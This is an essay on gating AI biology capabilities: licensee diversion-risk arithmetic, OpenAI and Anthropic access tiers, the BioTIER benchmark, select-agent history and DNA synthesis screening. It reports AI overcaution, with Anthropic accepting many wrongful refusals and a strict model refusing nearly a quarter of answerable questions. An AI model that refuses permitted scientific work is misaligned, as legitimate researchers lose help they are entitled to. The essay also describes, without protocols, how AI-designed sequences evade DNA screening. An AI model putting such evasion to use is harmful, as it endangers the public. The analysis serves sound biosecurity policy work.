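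Suppose each licensee has a 0.01 per cent chance a year of diverting the capability or losing control of it. If *n* licensees fail independently, the chance of at least one diversion in a year is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That is about 2 per cent for 200 licensees and 39 per cent for 5,000. Over ten years, the chances are 18 and 99 per cent. With 5,000 licensees, there would be one diversion every two years on average. A company selling hacking tools would gladly accept that rate, but one selling help with dangerous viruses might not.

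A diversion leads to catastrophe only if whoever gets the capability wants to kill many people and is able to. Suppose one diversion in 1,000 leads to a pandemic that kills a million people. The larger programme then causes 500 expected deaths a year and the smaller one 20. To justify their access, the extra 4,800 licensees would have to save more than 480 lives a year, or one for every ten licensees. Companies that develop medicines might well manage that. If one diversion in 20 led to a pandemic, the extra licensees would have to save 24,000 lives a year, or five each. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

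A few years of experience won't show whether the diversion rate is low enough. If each of 200 licensees has a 0.01 per cent chance of a diversion each year, the programme has a 90 per cent chance of going five years without one. If the true rate were ten times higher, the chance would still be 37 per cent. A developer that licenses hacking tools can monitor misuse and tighten its rules if misuse increases, but in biology the first clear evidence that the rules were too loose could be a disaster.

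### The biological tiers

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised in biology and drug discovery, on 16 April 2026. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers. Access began with qualified businesses in the United States, and eligible organisations elsewhere have been able to get it since September. They must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users.

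A separate tier covers biological work on OpenAI's general models. The conditions in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* focus particularly on insiders and include regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. Customers must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI relies on the customer's word for much of this, although it can demand documents and end access at any time. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another scheme, which gives selected institutions a less restricted service after OpenAI considers their biosafety and security.

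Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology on Claude Fable 5. An August update cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still passed on. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted many wrongful refusals because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Anthropic was also building an access programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. Vetted life scientists can now apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program.

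Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, is only a partial parallel because its access limits protect Google's business as well as the public. Academic researchers can apply for the model's parameters, but only for non-commercial use.

Many specialised design tools have no such restrictions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, has proposed that developers match access controls to the risk of each tool.

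Developers can also leave dangerous data out of training. The developers of Evo 2, an openly available model trained on DNA, excluded viruses known to infect humans, but another team restored some of the missing ability with further training. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to restrict the most dangerous data to vetted users and leave the rest open. Such restrictions would work best for data not yet published.

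### Withholding some content from verified researchers

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement for the worst risks. The benchmark, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published in July, sorts 542 test questions by danger. Developers would remove the most dangerous material from training data and refuse questions about it from everyone except researchers checking that the removal had worked. Verified scientists under institutional oversight could ask about other dual-use research, though developers could still restrict answers about *select agents*, the pathogens and toxins that the US government controls most tightly. Anyone could ask about the rest of biology.

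If no licensee can get a capability, adding licensees doesn't make its diversion more likely. In the example, a developer could admit all 5,000 scientists for ordinary work without a 39 per cent yearly chance that at least one of them would divert the most dangerous capability. The drawback is that the few researchers who need that capability can't use it either.

Verified access to the dual-use material would still be hard to run. Marshall and colleagues warn that scientists may share credentials, impostors may fake them, and institutions vary in how well they can oversee research. Developers also find it harder to verify people's intentions than their identities.

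A misuse report that Anthropic published in September shows why affiliation is a poor guide to risk. *Anthropic Park*, Wain-Hobson's critical commentary on the report, discusses its five biological cases. In one, a researcher at an institution Anthropic considered credible used Claude from an unsupported region to plan work on a bird flu virus with greater pandemic potential. Anthropic judged that Claude had given mainly clerical help. If the researcher had lived in a supported region, a check of affiliation alone might have approved the account. In another case, the operator regained access within days of a ban. These cases don't establish that anyone intended an attack, and Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reported that the findings met some scepticism.

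BioTIER's proposal would also achieve little if only one developer adopted it. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on the 398 questions they think models shouldn't answer for ordinary users. The strictest model refused 96.4 per cent and the most permissive 5.6 per cent. The strictest also refused almost a quarter of the questions it should have answered, mostly those close to dangerous topics. The test records whether a model gives a substantive answer, but not whether the answer is correct or useful, so it doesn't show how much the permissive models would help an attacker.

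The same model's refusal rate can also change over time. Between May and July, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent. A developer that relies on refusals to withhold the most dangerous content would have to keep testing them after release.

### The anthrax letters

Congress ordered the first US rules on access to select agents in 1996, after a man obtained plague bacteria by mail order. The rules required laboratories to register before sending or receiving listed agents, but laboratories that only kept them did not have to register. The health and agriculture departments now run the scheme together as the Federal Select Agent Program.

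In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had authorised access to the bacteria, so if the FBI was right, the attack was misuse by a licence holder. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors brought charges, and no court tested the evidence.

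The FBI had linked the spores genetically to a flask in Ivins's care. A National Academies committee that reviewed the science in 2011 found the evidence consistent with that link but weaker than the Justice Department had suggested, and concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not judge the rest of the investigation or whether Ivins was guilty. These doubts matter less for licensing than for the case against Ivins, because few laboratories held the strain in the letters. Someone with authorised access, or someone who got the strain from such a person, therefore remains a likely source.

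Congress tightened the rules in 2002, long before the FBI named Ivins. Laboratories had to register even if they only possessed select agents, and anyone with access had to pass an FBI check of criminal and other records. The checks can exclude a known criminal, but Ivins kept working at the Army laboratory for years after they began.

Rules introduced in 2012 deal with insiders more directly. They place the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, in a group called Tier 1. Laboratories must assess people's suitability before giving them access to these agents and continue to assess it afterwards. OpenAI's insider controls follow similar reasoning. But an AI developer sees only what a person types, so it may miss strange behavior that colleagues in a laboratory might notice.

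### Did more laboratories mean more risk?

The stricter rules coincided with a large increase in biodefence spending. The number of registered laboratories at the second-highest level of biological containment rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, according to the US Government Accountability Office. For the total risk to stay level, the average risk per laboratory would have had to fall by about 70 per cent. Nobody seems to have measured whether it did. The number of laboratories is also only a rough guide to how many people had access, because several laboratories can belong to one institution and share its staff and security.

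Investigators have not publicly traced any biological attack since 2001 to a registered US laboratory. This is weak evidence that the rules worked, because such attacks were already rare before the rules. The laboratories also produced research on vaccines and treatments, which could reduce the harm from an attack or a natural outbreak.

Accidents show that vetting individuals isn't enough. In 2015, the US Defense Department discovered that its laboratory at Dugway, Utah, had for years been sending out anthrax samples that staff wrongly believed were dead. Dozens of laboratories received live bacteria, though there were no known infections. One licensee's faulty procedure had caused many diversions. An AI tier could fail in the same way if a widely used contractor lost control of its accounts. The calculation at the start of this section leaves out such failures because it treats licensees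 as independent.

The registration rules probably made each laboratory safer, but the number of laboratories grew, which offset some of the improvement and may have outweighed it. An AI developer can avoid part of this problem by admitting more scientists to its general biology tier without giving all of them the same access to its most dangerous capabilities.

### Made-to-order DNA

An attacker who gets dangerous advice from a model still needs materials and laboratory skill. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to mid-2025 AI models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete virology-related laboratory tasks. In a separate study of biology tasks done on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Chan and colleagues, who review both studies, also cite an argument that practical skill is a smaller barrier than such studies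 suggest.

Controls on materials can stop some attacks that a licensing system misses, which is one reason RAND advises controlling what an attacker needs besides the model. For example, laboratories commonly order custom-made DNA from companies. The supplier can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

Suppose the chance that someone diverts a licence and then tries to order dangerous DNA is 2 per cent a year. If screening stops nine in ten orders for dangerous DNA, the chance that one succeeds falls to 0.2 per cent. This assumes that people who passed the licence check are no more likely than anyone else to pass the DNA screening. But a scientist at a respected institution may pass both, and someone who already works with a dangerous pathogen may not need to order anything.

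In practice, screening has been much less reliable than nine in ten. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. AI can make screening harder by designing sequences that do not closely resemble known threats. A team led by Microsoft researchers found in 2025 that screening software missed many such designs. After upgrades, the software still missed about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Some laboratories could also make their own DNA on benchtop machines instead of ordering it from suppliers that screen.

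Governments have been slow to require screening. A US framework issued in 2024 would have made federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 a presidential order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

The suppliers with the weakest checks matter most, because an attacker needs only one company to fill the order. Raising the detection rate at careful suppliers from 97 to 99 per cent helps little if the attacker can buy from one that doesn't screen at all, so a requirement that covers every supplier may reduce the risk more than better screening software at a few.

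Licensed AI may help improve the software. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers trusted developers sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind for work that includes screening and early outbreak detection. AI developers could also require their biology customers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen every order. Most honest laboratories would lose little from this rule, and developers would not have to judge anyone's intentions.
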